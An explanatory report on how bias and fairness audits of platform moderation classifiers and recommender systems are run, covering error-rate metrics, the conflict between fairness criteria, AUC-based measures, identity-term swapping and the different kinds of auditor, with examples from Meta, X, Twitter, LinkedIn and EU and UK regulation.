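# Bias and Fairness Audits of Platforms' Content-Moderation and Recommendation Systems

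## What is audited and what counts as bias

A bias or fairness audit of an online platform is a systematic check of whether the platform's automated systems treat some groups worse than others. Most audits examine either a moderation classifier or a recommender system. A moderation classifier is a machine-learning model that scores posts for policy violations such as hate speech. The score can lead to removal, demotion (showing the post lower down or to fewer people), human review or no action. A recommender system is the models and rules that choose and order what each user sees. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X (formerly Twitter) all use both, and keep much of how these systems work secret.

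Audits for discrimination predate internet platforms. In the 1950s, American community groups sent out pairs of testers, alike in every relevant way except race, to ask about the same housing (Turner and James, 2015, *Discrimination as an Object of Measurement*). The first national survey using this method, in 1977, ran 3,264 paired tests in 40 metropolitan areas. British sociologists tested employers and landlords with matched actors in the 1960s and soon added written job applications, which gave them exact control over what the employer saw (Riach and Rich, 2002, *Field Experiments of Discrimination in the Market Place*). In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) proposed similar tests of internet platforms and set out five designs: reading the code, collecting what ordinary users see, querying the platform by script, running fake accounts, and recruiting people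 to act as testers. They also noted that housing studies estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general, so no single landlord mattered much, whereas an algorithm audit usually targets one named company, which will probably fight back.

### One post, from upload to feed

Suppose someone posts a joke on Facebook or Instagram containing a slur that their own community has reclaimed. A model predicts whether the post is hate speech, and a separate system uses that prediction to delete the post, demote it or send it to a human reviewer, as the platforms' owner, Meta, describes in *How enforcement technology works* (2022). The platform acts when the model's score is above a threshold, and different actions can have different thresholds. For example, a platform might remove everything above 0.95 and send anything between 0.7 and 0.95 to a human reviewer (the numbers are made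 up).

A person may not review a post even when another user reports it, because Meta uses its technology to resolve reports where it can analyse the content. When human reviewers do decide, Meta trains the model on their decisions. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company is experimenting with more advanced AI in enforcement and plans to move to "AI-first enforcement" wherever the new systems consistently outperform the old ones. Meta says people will still make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts.

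If the joke isn't removed, it is ranked against other posts. Facebook's Feed starts with posts from a user's friends, Pages and Groups, excluding any flagged as violations. A lightweight model narrows these to about 500, as Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* explains. Meta has more than 100 prediction models for Feed, which estimate, for example, how likely the user is to comment on, share or hide a post. The system combines the estimates into a relevance score for each post and sorts the posts by score.

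X has published much of its code for the same job. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, followed a single post through the 2025 release. Some 1,700 candidate posts go in, a model predicts 15 kinds of engagement for each, and the base score is a weighted sum:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₅p₁₅

Each p is the predicted probability that this viewer will respond in a particular way, such as liking the post or replying to it, and each w is the value X assigns to that response. The system then applies multipliers to the score. With the default settings in the code, it multiplies the score of a reply by someone the viewer does not follow by 0.75 for being a reply and by 0.75 again for coming from outside the viewer's network, which leaves 56.25% of the original score.

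Moderation and ranking overlap. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023) treats moderation as the first stage of the recommender. The ranking signals that Meta lists include the likelihood that a post breaks the rules and the number of confirmed violations on its author's account. A wrongful removal may therefore reduce the reach of the author's later posts, though Meta does not disclose by how much.

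Platforms rank ads separately from other content. Ad delivery is the platform's choice of which users, among those an advertiser targeted, see an ad, and it typically works by auction. Each time a slot opens in someone's feed, the platform multiplies each advertiser's bid by the predicted chance that this person will respond, usually adjusts for the quality of the ad, and shows the winner. Suppose a job ad targets both men and women and bids $2 a click. If the model predicts that men click 1.5% of the time and women 1%, the ad is worth 3 cents when shown to a man and 2 cents when shown to a woman. If a rival ad is worth 2.5 cents for every user, the job ad wins only the auctions for men, so no women see it even though the advertiser targeted them too.

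### Counting the errors

A threshold turns a score into a yes-or-no decision. Each post then falls into one of four cells, depending on the decision and whether the post breaks the policy. The counts below are invented for a set of 1,000 posts, 100 of which break the policy.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating post | 80 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) | 100 |
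| Permitted post | 45 (false positives) | 855 (true negatives) | 900 |

The false positive rate is the share of permitted posts that the classifier wrongly flags, here 45 / (45 + 855) = 5%. The false negative rate is the share of violating posts that it misses, here 20 / (80 + 20) = 20%. Flagging permitted posts is called over-moderation, and failing to flag violating posts is called under-moderation.

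Here, 45 of the 125 flags are mistaken, or 36%. This share is different from both rates, but it is easy to confuse with the false positive rate, and confusing them makes the platform look better. A classifier can have a false positive rate of 5% while more than a third of the posts it flags are innocent, because most posts are innocent.

A fairness auditor fills in the table once for each group. Suppose the false positive rate is 10% for permitted posts in African American English and 5% for other permitted posts. This difference of five percentage points is a disparity. If a tenth of permitted posts are in African American English, the overall false positive rate is 5.5%, and the disparity can't be seen from that figure alone. Choosing which rate should be equal across groups is a separate decision.

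Real gaps can be much bigger. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial moderation services, which websites rent instead of building their own. One test set held 200 toxic and 200 non-toxic sentences about Jewish people, and Google's service flagged 385 of the 400. Since at most 200 of those flags could be correct, the service wrongly flagged at least 185 of the 200 non-toxic sentences, a false positive rate of at least 92.5%.

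Lowering the threshold for flagging comments catches more toxic ones but also flags more harmless ones. On a set of ordinary online comments, Google's service missed 1.8% of the toxic ones and flagged 58.4% of the harmless ones, while Perspective API, from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, missed 20.9% and wrongly flagged 3.3%. Such differences come partly from the quality of the models and partly from where the threshold is set. Meta describes the same trade-off in its own systems, which remove millions of innocent posts if they are too aggressive and miss near-copies of banned material if they are too lax.

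### Where unfairness gets in

Bias can come from training labels. A classifier learns from examples that people have marked as hateful or not, so it also learns their labeling habits. In the research that Hartmann and colleagues review, surface features of African American English correlate with the hate speech label more strongly than those of white-aligned English. Hateful posts also often name the group they attack, so a model can learn to treat a word like "black" as evidence of hate. The five services did rely on such words.

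Moderation systems can also perform differently across languages. Most research has tested classifiers in English, and studies of other languages often find worse performance. Meta reported in March 2026 that its newer systems cover the languages spoken by 98% of people online, while its older ones covered about 80 languages. Meta did not publish error rates by language with that figure, so it doesn't show how accurate the systems are in each language.

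A threshold can be unfair without anyone intending it. If one group's harmless posts tend to score higher than another's, using the same threshold for both produces more false positives in the first group. A threshold can also work for one kind of hate and fail on another. On a partly machine-written set of implicit hate (stereotype and insinuation, mostly without slurs), Perspective API scored a random toxic sentence higher than a random harmless one about 83% of the time, but still missed 75.4% of the toxic sentences. Applying the threshold discarded a good deal of the information in the scores.

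The most likely source of bias in a recommender is its engagement prediction, because it projects past behaviour into the future and someone has to decide which behaviour counts. Meßmer and Degeling give the example of Facebook, which once weighted emoji reactions, including the angry one, five times as heavily as a like. Critics said this spread misinformation and violent content, and Facebook reversed the change.

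A system can produce this kind of skew without a rule about the group affected. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) compared X's algorithmic feed with the chronological feed of the accounts a user follows. The algorithmic feed raised right-leaning content by more than 22% for left-leaning users and cut left-leaning content by 17% for right-leaning users. The 2025 code includes an optional layer, built on X's language model Grok, that labels posts as left, right or neutral, but Bekavac and Mayer found no filter, multiplier or model input that uses the label. The two studies may cover different versions of the system, so the code findings may not apply to the feed that was audited. Still, predictions of which users will engage with which posts could be enough to produce such a pattern.

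Appeals come last, and they correct errors only for people who appeal, so a low number of appeals is poor evidence of a low error rate. A group that appeals less often, because the form is in the wrong language or because its members have given up, has fewer of its wrongful removals reversed. Giving up is a real possibility. Hartmann and colleagues cite work in which wrongful removal of disability-related posts led people to censor themselves and drift away from the platform.

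### Who bears it

False positives harm the speaker, while false negatives harm the people targeted by the abuse. The five services over-moderated reclaimed slurs and counter-speech (replies that challenge hate, often in its own vocabulary), so the joke described earlier would have been at risk. They also flagged too much harmless content about LGBTQIA+ people and missed a lot of implicit hate against them. If a platform lowered its flagging threshold to catch more of that hate, it would also flag more harmless posts by LGBTQIA+ people.

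These test sets group sentences by the people they are about and contain little information about who wrote them. A high error rate on sentences about Muslims hurts anyone who writes about Muslims, but finding out whether Muslim users lose more posts than other users requires data on authors.

Viewers can lose out without knowing it, as when women are never shown a job ad. Creators have a different complaint, that their posts stay up but reach fewer people. X's 2023 code multiplied the scores of accounts with the blue checkmark, which anyone can buy, by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for viewers who did not. The 2025 release no longer applies these boosts, but its ranking model still uses the checkmark as an input, with unknown weight. Selling reach is not in itself discrimination by race or sex, but it becomes relevant to a fairness audit if some groups buy the checkmark less often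 than others.

It is therefore risky to judge a whole system by auditing one stage. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021) make this point in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* with hiring studies, most of which stop at the interview invitation. Of more than 100 such studies in one review, only 13 followed applicants to the job offer, and those showed substantial further discrimination after the invitation. An auditor who tests only a platform's classifier likewise learns nothing about its reviewers, appeals or ranking.

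### Why these systems are hard to check

Secrecy is the most obvious obstacle to audits, and publishing code only partly removes it. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 points in X's release where running code depends on something X withheld. All 30 ranking weights default to zero in the public code, with the real values set elsewhere. The code also shows that Grok can label a post "spam" or "low quality", but not the criteria for either label. Companies keep some of this information secret to protect trade secrets and to stop spammers from learning the rules.

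Because platforms personalise what each user sees, auditors have no single feed to inspect. Sandvig and colleagues observed that a platform may never generate the same page twice, so one person's experience is weak evidence of a pattern across users. An auditor needs many real or simulated users, varied enough to cover the groups in question.

The systems also keep changing. X released its recommender again in January 2026, and according to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), the weights it published that August cut the value of a predicted reply from 13.5 to 5.0. A 2% chance that a given viewer will reply now adds 0.10 points to a post's score, down from 0.27. Findings about the old ranking may not hold for the new one. Old code can also mislead auditors. The 2025 release still contained three pipelines from 2023 that nothing called any more, and a reader who missed this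 could have reported on mechanisms X had already retired.

Platforms mostly do not know their users' race, religion or sexual orientation, so even full access to their code and logs would not give auditors this information. Auditors often use inferred attributes, which are group labels estimated from names, places or language. These labels are sometimes wrong, and random errors mix the groups together, which tends to make a disparity look smaller than it is. Auditors can also ask people directly, but many are reluctant to discuss race or income with a researcher.

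### Who does the auditing

In a company-run audit, the platform's own staff examine the system. They have the most access, but they answer to the company. In a contracted audit, the platform pays another firm to examine the system. In an outside audit, the examiners are researchers, journalists or campaigners whom the platform neither pays nor directs. They often have only black-box access, meaning they can send inputs and observe outputs but cannot see the model, its data or its logs. The DRCF's *Algorithmic audit*, from the UK's digital regulators, also counts regulators among possible auditors. A regulator using its own legal powers fits none of these three categories.

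The word "independent" has two nearly opposite meanings when applied to audits. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to undergo a yearly "independent audit". The auditor is an external firm that the platform hires and pays, which makes it a contracted audit in this report's terms. Hartmann and colleagues use "independent" for third-party audits free of company interference, as distinct from internal and contracted ones. Meßmer and Degeling warned in 2023, before the first DSA audits, that without concrete rules for auditors the audits could become "audit-washing", in which a platform uses an audit to legitimise what it was already doing.

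## Who can run an audit, and what each auditor can and cannot do

Auditors who depend on a platform for money or permission can usually see much more of its systems than independent auditors can. Regulators are a partial exception, because the law lets them demand information. The table compares how five kinds of auditor typically work.

| Auditor | What it can see | Who pays | Who chooses the question | Who decides on publication | Main pressure |
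|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company team | Models, logs and live experiments, but often no data on race or religion | The platform | The platform's managers | The platform | Managers who may dislike the result |
| Contracted firm | What the platform agrees or has to show it | The platform | The contract, or the law for the EU's yearly audits | The platform, unless the contract or the law settles it | The wish to be hired again |
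| Regulator | What its legal powers cover | Taxpayers, or platforms through fees | The regulator, within its legal remit | The regulator, within confidentiality rules | Politics and court challenges |
| Outside researchers and journalists | Public posts, test accounts, users' records, and any data the platform must share | Universities, foundations, news outlets | They do | They do | Blocked access, legal threats, short funding |
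| Affected users acting together | Their own posts, feeds and penalties | Members and charities | They do | They do | Dismissal of their cases as anecdotes |

### What company teams can do

A platform's own staff can run experiments that nobody else can. When Twitter began ranking its home timeline with machine learning in 2016, it kept a random 1% of its users worldwide on the old chronological feed. Huszár, Hardt and colleagues used this group to test whether ranking favoured one side of politics in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021). They worked for Twitter, Hardt as a paid consultant.

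The control group included nearly 2 million daily active accounts, and the team compared it with a 4% sample of the other users, who had the ranked feed. For any set of tweets, the measure was:

amplification = (share of the ranked group who saw at least one of the tweets ÷ share of the control group who did) − 1

If 10% of the control group saw a party's tweets on a given day and 15% of the ranked group did, amplification would be 50%. A tweet counted as seen only if at least half of it stayed on screen for half a second, and only the platform could record that for millions of people.

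The team followed 3,634 accounts of national legislators in Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Spain, the UK and the US from April to mid-August 2020. In every country except Germany, ranking amplified the largest mainstream party of the right significantly more than its rival on the left. The gap was widest in Canada, where amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. In the UK it was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. Far-left and far-right parties generally got less amplification than moderate ones.

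However, when the team measured each politician separately, party made no significant difference, so an auditor who had measured only individuals would have reported no bias. Both results can be true because a group's amplification depends on how much its members' audiences overlap. Suppose two politicians reach the same 10% of users on the old feed, and ranking raises each politician's reach to 15%. Each has an amplification of 50%. If they still reach the same people, the pair's amplification is also 50%. If they now reach entirely different people, their combined reach rises from 10% to 30%, an amplification of 200%.

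The findings on US news outlets were weaker. With one set of media ratings, ranking amplified the partisan right only marginally more than the partisan left, and a second set gave somewhat different results. Ranking also affected the control group, whose members saw posts that others had shared after finding them on ranked feeds, so the figures probably understate the effect. Huszár and colleagues did not establish why the disparity arose.

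Twitter tried a second approach in the summer of 2021: paying outsiders to look for bias. Twitter (2021) released the model and code it had used to crop photos, and gave entrants a week to find harms it had missed. According to Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* (2021), four judges scored the entries by type of harm, severity and number of users affected, and awarded $7,000 in five prizes. Building the scoring rubric was the hardest part, because existing research offered little help in putting a value on a harm.

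Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student, won the top prize of $3,500 by showing that Twitter's image-cropping model preferred younger, lighter and slimmer faces, as HotHardware reported in *Twitter Image Crop Algorithm Shows Racial, Age And Body Type Biases*. Other entrants found that it favoured Latin script over Arabic and light-skinned emoji over dark ones, according to 9to5Mac. A company team might not think to test for these biases. But Twitter chose which system to open, and it was already abandoning this one after its own audit had found racial and gender bias. Nobody has shown that a platform would open its hate speech classifier to strangers, and spammers would be eager to take part.

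### When managers can say no

Everyday fairness work inside companies is less impressive. *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (Yan, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) draws on 2022 interviews with 11 engineers and researchers who built recommender systems at seven big technology companies. Every company had a fairness team, but it typically got involved only after a model was running on real users. Most interviewees could decide whether to act on the team's advice. One would normally drop a single input if asked, but a fix that needed a lot of work called for "another broader discussion". About half struggled to reuse fairness metrics their companies had used earlier, because the metrics were poorly documented.

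Managers can also stop the work. In July 2020, NBC News reported that in 2019 Facebook researchers had studied an automated system for disabling Instagram accounts and found it about 50% more likely to disable the accounts of users whose activity suggested they were Black than those of users whose activity suggested they were white. Three current and former employees told NBC that managers then told the researchers to stop and not to share the research with colleagues (The Hill, *Facebook researchers say findings on racial bias were ignored by superiors*). Instagram later launched a slightly different version and barred staff from testing it for racial bias.

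Business Insider (2020) reported that Facebook did not deny telling researchers to stop, but called their method flawed. Alex Schultz, a Facebook vice president, denied that the company had ignored research and said it had set extra standards for rigorous and ethical analysis of bias. A spokeswoman said the company was working out how to responsibly measure products by race.

The objection to the method may have been right. The 50% figure compares how often the system disabled accounts, without separating correct decisions from mistakes, and the researchers had inferred users' race from their behaviour. A fair test would also have checked how many of the disabled accounts had broken the rules. That was a reason to do a better study, but the ban on testing the new version prevented one.

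Several of the teams that might have done such studies no longer exist. In November 2022, Twitter dismissed its whole machine-learning ethics team, which had run the bounty (VentureBeat). Two months earlier, Meta had disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, which looked for ethical problems in products (Fortune, 2022). Meta later split up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the staff to generative AI. A spokesman said they would continue to support responsible AI work across the company (The Decoder, *Meta splits Responsible AI team between generative AI and AI infrastructure*). In January 2025, the head of Meta's civil rights team, Roy Austin Jr., left the same week Meta loosened its hate speech rules and ended its diversity programs (Axios, 2025). Meta may still test for bias internally, but outsiders are less likely to hear about it.

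Some companies still publish. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, June 2026), by LinkedIn staff, describes a system for measuring racial fairness. Only about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have told the company their race or ethnicity, so the system estimates probabilities from surnames and locations. One team holds these estimates and another holds the ranking data. Encryption lets them calculate group averages without either team seeing the other's records.

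They reported results for two ranking systems without naming them. The first ranks members. To test it, they merged the racial categories into two groups, one of Black, Hispanic and Native American members and one of everyone else. They then checked whether the lower-placed of two neighbours in the ranking turned out to be the better match, and found no significant sign of unfair ordering in the top six places. The second system recommends items to members, and its quality did not differ significantly across six racial and ethnic groups.

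These results are only partly reassuring. Inferring race tends to hide disparities, here because a member whose race is hard to infer from their name and location counts almost equally towards every group. The criterion was also lenient because LinkedIn looked for confidence intervals that did not overlap, and two groups can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap slightly. In the second test, every group scored below 80% of the system's overall quality score, so the members tested were probably unlike the full user base. The tests exclude people outside the US and in some US states with strict privacy laws. LinkedIn published the method in far more detail than the findings, and outsiders cannot rerun either test.

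### Contracted firms

A contracted auditor may get to interview staff and inspect internal systems, but the platform pays the auditor. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics' *A diverse auditing ecosystem is needed to uncover algorithmic risks* raised the concern that firms auditing platforms under the DSA will please their clients to keep the contract, as happens in financial auditing. Both groups run outside audits and were asking for funding for such work, so they are not neutral. Their concern is still reasonable, because a platform can replace its auditor, as X has done.

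The best-known voluntary civil rights audit of a platform is the one of Facebook that Laura Murphy, a former American Civil Liberties Union executive, led from 2018 to 2020. Facebook agreed to it after pressure from civil rights groups and members of Congress. *Facebook's Civil Rights Audit* (Murphy and Cacace, 2020) covered only the US and the main Facebook app. The auditors consulted more than 100 organisations, which picked the priority topics, and Facebook assigned three staff to help full time and more than 15 others to help part of the time. Facebook had not initially promised to publish anything, but agreed to do so under pressure from advocates. Meta later commissioned a narrower review of its moderation in Israel and Palestine.

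The chapter on algorithms takes up seven of the roughly 100 pages. It mostly describes procedures and contains no error rates by group. Facebook had built a tool called Fairness Flow, which checks training data for gaps and compares a model's accuracy across groups. During India's 2019 election, staff used it on a model that picked out political posts for human review. If the model had underestimated the risk in one language, that language would have received too few reviewers. But using the tool was voluntary, not all teams had access to it, and those that did had applied it only a few times.

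Murphy and Cacace could not judge whether it worked, partly because it was new and partly because Facebook had not given them full details. They recommended making fairness checks and training compulsory for every team that builds models. Facebook did not have to comply, and there was no formal system for enforcing the recommendations (Los Angeles Times, 2020). Facebook did promise to hire a vice president for civil rights, a job Austin took in 2021 and left four years later.

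The auditors had less access than they knew. In November 2021 The Washington Post reported on a two-year internal Facebook project that studied which groups hate speech targeted and what the company's classifier caught. According to an internal document from April 2020, about 90% of the hate speech subject to removal expressed contempt and disgust for white people and men, though the period the document covered is unclear. The classifier kept missing the most derogatory racist posts. The researchers presented their findings to company leaders in December 2019, seven months before the civil rights audit ended.

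Murphy said Facebook had told her it did not record which groups hate speech targeted, and that it never shared these figures with the auditors. Facebook replied that it had approached the audit with "transparency and openness". It said it had rejected much of the researchers' plan because the plan would have reduced automatic removals of some other hate speech, such as claims that women are inferior. That may justify rejecting the plan, but it does not explain why the auditors never saw the data. A contracted auditor can only ask for data it knows or suspects exists.

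### Regulators

Regulators don't need a platform's goodwill. The DSA has special rules for platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, which requires at least 45 million monthly EU users. LinkedIn, X, TikTok and Meta's main platforms are among them, and the Commission added ChatGPT, Roblox and Reddit in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Fines for breaches can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

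Four provisions matter most to an audit:

- Under Article 40(1) of the Digital Services Act, which the European Parliament and Council adopted in 2022, the Commission or the responsible national regulator can demand the data it needs to check compliance.
- Article 40(3) obliges the platform to explain, on request, how it designed its algorithms, how they work and how it tests them.
- Article 69 allows inspections. Officials can enter the premises, copy records and require explanations of IT systems and algorithms.
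- Under Article 72, the Commission can order access to databases and algorithms as part of routine monitoring, as the text in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)* sets out.

Article 40(3) is especially useful for fairness audits because it covers testing. Unlike Murphy, a regulator has the power to ask whether a platform has ever compared its classifier's error rates between groups, and then to demand the results under Article 40(1).

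In the UK, the communications regulator Ofcom has comparable powers under the Online Safety Act 2023. It can require a platform to provide information, including a live remote view of its algorithms running or being tested. It can also require a report by a "skilled person", an expert whom Ofcom appoints or approves and the platform pays.

Neither the Commission nor Ofcom appears to have published a case that used these powers to compare how a platform treats different groups. The Commission's recent findings on recommenders concern other harms. Its November 2026 announcement, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, is about "rabbit holes", in which the feed shows people more and more harmful content as they interact with it. The Commission thinks TikTok failed to assess this risk properly, particularly for minors and vulnerable adults, according to Telecompaper's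 *EU says TikTok feeds failing to protect users' mental health*. The Commission's July 2026 findings against Facebook and Instagram were about addictive design, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026).

The law leaves room for fairness cases. Very large platforms must assess risks to fundamental rights, including non-discrimination. The UK act is mainly about illegal content and the protection of children, so Ofcom would have to connect a fairness question to one of those duties. It could ask, for example, whether a classifier misses more illegal hate against Muslims than against other groups. In the US, the Department of Housing and Urban Development used discrimination law in March 2019 to charge Facebook with discriminating in its delivery of housing ads, as well as in the targeting tools it gave advertisers.

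### Outside researchers and affected users

Outsiders can sometimes measure what a company would rather not discuss. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) compared Twitter users' ranked timelines with their chronological ones, without using the group that Twitter had held back from ranking. For each account, it subtracted the number of tweets in the chronological timelines from the number in the ranked ones. The difference was far higher for the account of Elon Musk, who had bought the company in 2022, than for any other. Musk denied reports that Twitter had artificially boosted the account's reach. It would have been awkward for an employee to publish that finding, and the people most likely to try had already lost their jobs.

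The researchers could do this because people can see their own feeds, but most moderation is hidden from users. A researcher can see that a post is gone, but often can't tell whether a classifier, a human reviewer or the author removed it. Some researchers can now apply for non-public data under the DSA as "vetted researchers", a status granted by a national regulator.

Affected users know things that logs don't record, such as whether a slur was a joke between friends. But they can only describe individual cases, not show how common those cases are. Rashad Robinson, then president of the civil rights group Color of Change, told The Washington Post that Facebook used to dismiss complaints about moderation as isolated incidents and ask, "Do you have data to support that?" Facebook's own researchers had data that largely supported the complaints about hate speech that stayed up.

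Users can narrow this gap by pooling their evidence. Through data donation, they give researchers records of what a platform showed them or did to them. This can turn separate complaints into a sample, though people who feel wronged are more likely to join. Users can also influence others' audits, as the civil rights groups did when they picked the topics for Murphy. Meßmer and Degeling recommend involving representatives of affected people from the planning stage. Facebook's audit suggests that this helps auditors choose questions but does not guarantee the data to answer them.

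### Are only outsiders credible, and can only insiders measure?

Twitter's amplification study is good evidence that a company's audit of itself can be credible. The company published an embarrassing result along with its method and limits, and Platformer praised the decision in *How Twitter got research right*. But the public sees only the company studies that managers release. If managers publish some and stop others, as Facebook's reportedly did, the published record could make platforms look fairer than they are, even if every published study is honest.

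Only insiders can answer some questions properly. To find out whether Instagram wrongly disables more Black users' accounts, an auditor needs a full list of disabled accounts, a fresh judgement on whether each one broke the rules, comparable data on accounts that stayed up, and some estimate of users' race. Only the platform has the lists. But the 2023 Twitter study shows that outsiders can measure amplification, and LinkedIn's trouble with race data shows that insiders can also lack data they need.

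Anyone commissioning an audit can address part of the problem in the contract by establishing the right to publish before work starts and requiring the platform to list its existing internal research on the subject. Anyone judging a finished audit needs to know who could have blocked publication and which data requests the platform refused. If the auditor kept no list of refusals, a finding of no bias is hard to interpret.

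## Choosing the fairness measure, the groups and the sample

Each fairness measure tests a different complaint and needs different data. Facebook's study of disabled Instagram accounts, for example, couldn't support a complaint about wrongful decisions. An auditor who chooses the measure after collecting the sample may find that the sample lacks the necessary data.

### Four gaps and the complaints they answer

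For each group, an auditor counts true positives (TP), false positives (FP), true negatives (TN) and false negatives (FN), as in the earlier table of 1,000 posts. The auditor then calculates a rate for each group and subtracts one rate from the other.

| Gap in | Rate for each group | Complaint it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging rate | (TP + FP) / all posts | "They take down our posts more often than other people's." |
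| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | "They take down our posts when we've broken no rule." |
| False negative rate | FN / (FN + TP) | "They leave up abuse aimed at us." |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | "When they flag us, they're wrong more often." |

The flagging rate is the easiest measure to calculate because nobody has to judge whether each post broke the rules. Differences in flagging rates are also the easiest for a platform to dismiss, since it can reply that one group breaks the rules more often. Precision requires judgements only on flagged posts, so a platform can calculate it by rechecking what it removed. The two error rates are harder to calculate because the auditor also needs a sample of posts that the system did not flag.

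The word "group" usually means a post's authors in complaints about wrongful removal, but its targets in complaints about missed abuse.

### Why equal precision and equal error rates conflict

Groups often differ in how many of their posts break the rules. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, had people label 1.8 million online comments. They found 8% of all comments toxic, but 28% of those that mentioned gay people. (These are comments about gay people, many of them presumably attacks, so the figure says nothing about how gay people behave.)

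Now take two groups of 1,000 posts, A with 80 violating posts and B with 280, and two invented classifiers.

| Classifier | Group | Violating posts caught | Permitted posts flagged | False negative rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 64 of 80 | 46 of 920 | 20% | 5% | 58% |
| First | B | 224 of 280 | 36 of 720 | 20% | 5% | 86% |
| Second | A | 64 of 80 | 16 of 920 | 20% | 1.7% | 80% |
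| Second | B | 224 of 280 | 56 of 720 | 20% | 7.8% | 80% |

The first classifier has equal error rates, but a flag on a group A post is far more likely to be a mistake. The second has equal precision, but it flags permitted posts from group B more than four times as often as those from group A. No amount of tuning removes the conflict. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the four quantities obey an equation, where p is the share of a group's posts that break the rules:

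false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − false negative rate)

If a classifier has the same precision and false negative rate for both groups but the prevalence p differs between them, its false positive rates must also differ, unless it makes no false positives.

Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a high-risk label. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk label was equally accurate for both races. Both were right, and the tool couldn't pass both tests because 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants in the data reoffended.

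Smola and Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem* that no finite list of fairness criteria can certify a system as fair. Each criterion compares the average of some quantity between two groups. All the averages on a finite list can match while the groups' data still differ, and then some other quantity has unequal averages. That quantity may be one nobody has any reason to care about, but the result is still a good argument for starting from a complaint instead of running every measure in a software package.

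Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) are more optimistic. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, they point out that practitioners rarely need exact equality, and show that many models can satisfy all three criteria within a small margin even when p differs moderately between groups. For example, if 8% of one group's posts and 12% of another's break the rules, a classifier with 80% precision and a 20% false negative rate for both groups has false positive rates of 1.7% and 2.7%, a difference many people would accept.

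Moderation error rates are often small, so a margin set in percentage points can allow a large ratio between groups' error rates. Bell and colleagues suggest that a gap of 2, 5 or even 10 points may be satisfactory in some settings. The second classifier in the table would pass with a 10-point margin.

The false positive rate is usually a better measure than precision for complaints about wrongful removal, because the people harmed are those whose posts followed the rules. Precision is more useful to a human reviewer deciding how far to trust a flag.

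### Measures that need no threshold

All four gaps depend on where the platform sets its threshold. An auditor testing a service that returns scores may not know what threshold its customers use, and a platform can change its own at any time. Borkan and colleagues therefore proposed measures based on AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen violating post scores higher than a randomly chosen permitted one. An AUC of 1 means the classifier scores every violating post above every permitted one, and 0.5 means it ranks them no better than chance.

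They calculate three AUCs for each group, comparing it with the "background", meaning all other posts:

- **Subgroup AUC** is the chance that a violating post from the group outscores a permitted post from the group. A low value means the classifier struggles to tell them apart.
- **BPSN AUC** (background positive, subgroup negative) is the chance that a violating background post outscores a permitted post from the group. A low value warns of false positives in the group.
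- **BNSP AUC** (background negative, subgroup positive) is the chance that a violating post from the group outscores a permitted background post. A low value warns of false negatives.

The first version of Perspective API's toxicity model shows why one metric isn't enough. On template sentences containing the word "homosexual", it had an excellent subgroup AUC (0.98) and BNSP AUC (1.0), but its BPSN AUC was only 0.43, meaning that a harmless sentence with that word usually scored higher than a toxic sentence without it. By the sixth version, which was trained with extra harmless examples, the BPSN AUC had risen to 0.91. On real comments, the improvement was mainly in short ones.

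AUC can also miss differences in error rates at the threshold a platform uses. Suppose harmless posts score 0.1 to 0.3 in the background and 0.3 to 0.5 in the group, while every toxic post scores above 0.7. All three AUCs are then perfect, but a platform with a threshold of 0.4 wrongly flags many of the group's harmless posts and none of the background's. An auditor who knows the real threshold should report error rates at that threshold as well.

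Some audits, including Hartmann and colleagues' audit of five moderation services, use an older measure called pinned AUC, which is computed on a mix of a group's posts and a sample of the whole dataset. Its inventors later found that it can mislead when the share of toxic posts differs between groups.

### Swapping only the identity term

Hartmann and colleagues note that a gap in error rates is evidence of bias only if the labels are right and the groups' posts are equally hard to judge. If one group's sample contains more borderline posts, its error rate will be higher even if the classifier ignores identity.

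Swapping gets around the second problem. The auditor takes a sentence, changes only the identity term, and records the change in score:

average change = mean of (score with the group's term − score with the comparison term)

Hartmann and colleagues did this with 34 pairs of neutral terms. On average, the services scored sentences with "gay" 0.24 higher than the same sentences with the majority term, on a scale from 0 to 1.

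The same idea works for yes-or-no decisions. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four large language models as hate speech classifiers on 421 sentence templates, each filled in for seven groups. For each group they calculated:

excess error = mean over templates of (error for this group − average error for the other six groups)

GLM-5.3-Flash seemed biased against Black people on the full test suite, where it wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about them and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. On identical templates, the excess was only 3.6 points (95% interval 0.2 to 7.8). Eight of the model's 13 false positives involved reclaimed slurs, which the suite included for only some of the groups.

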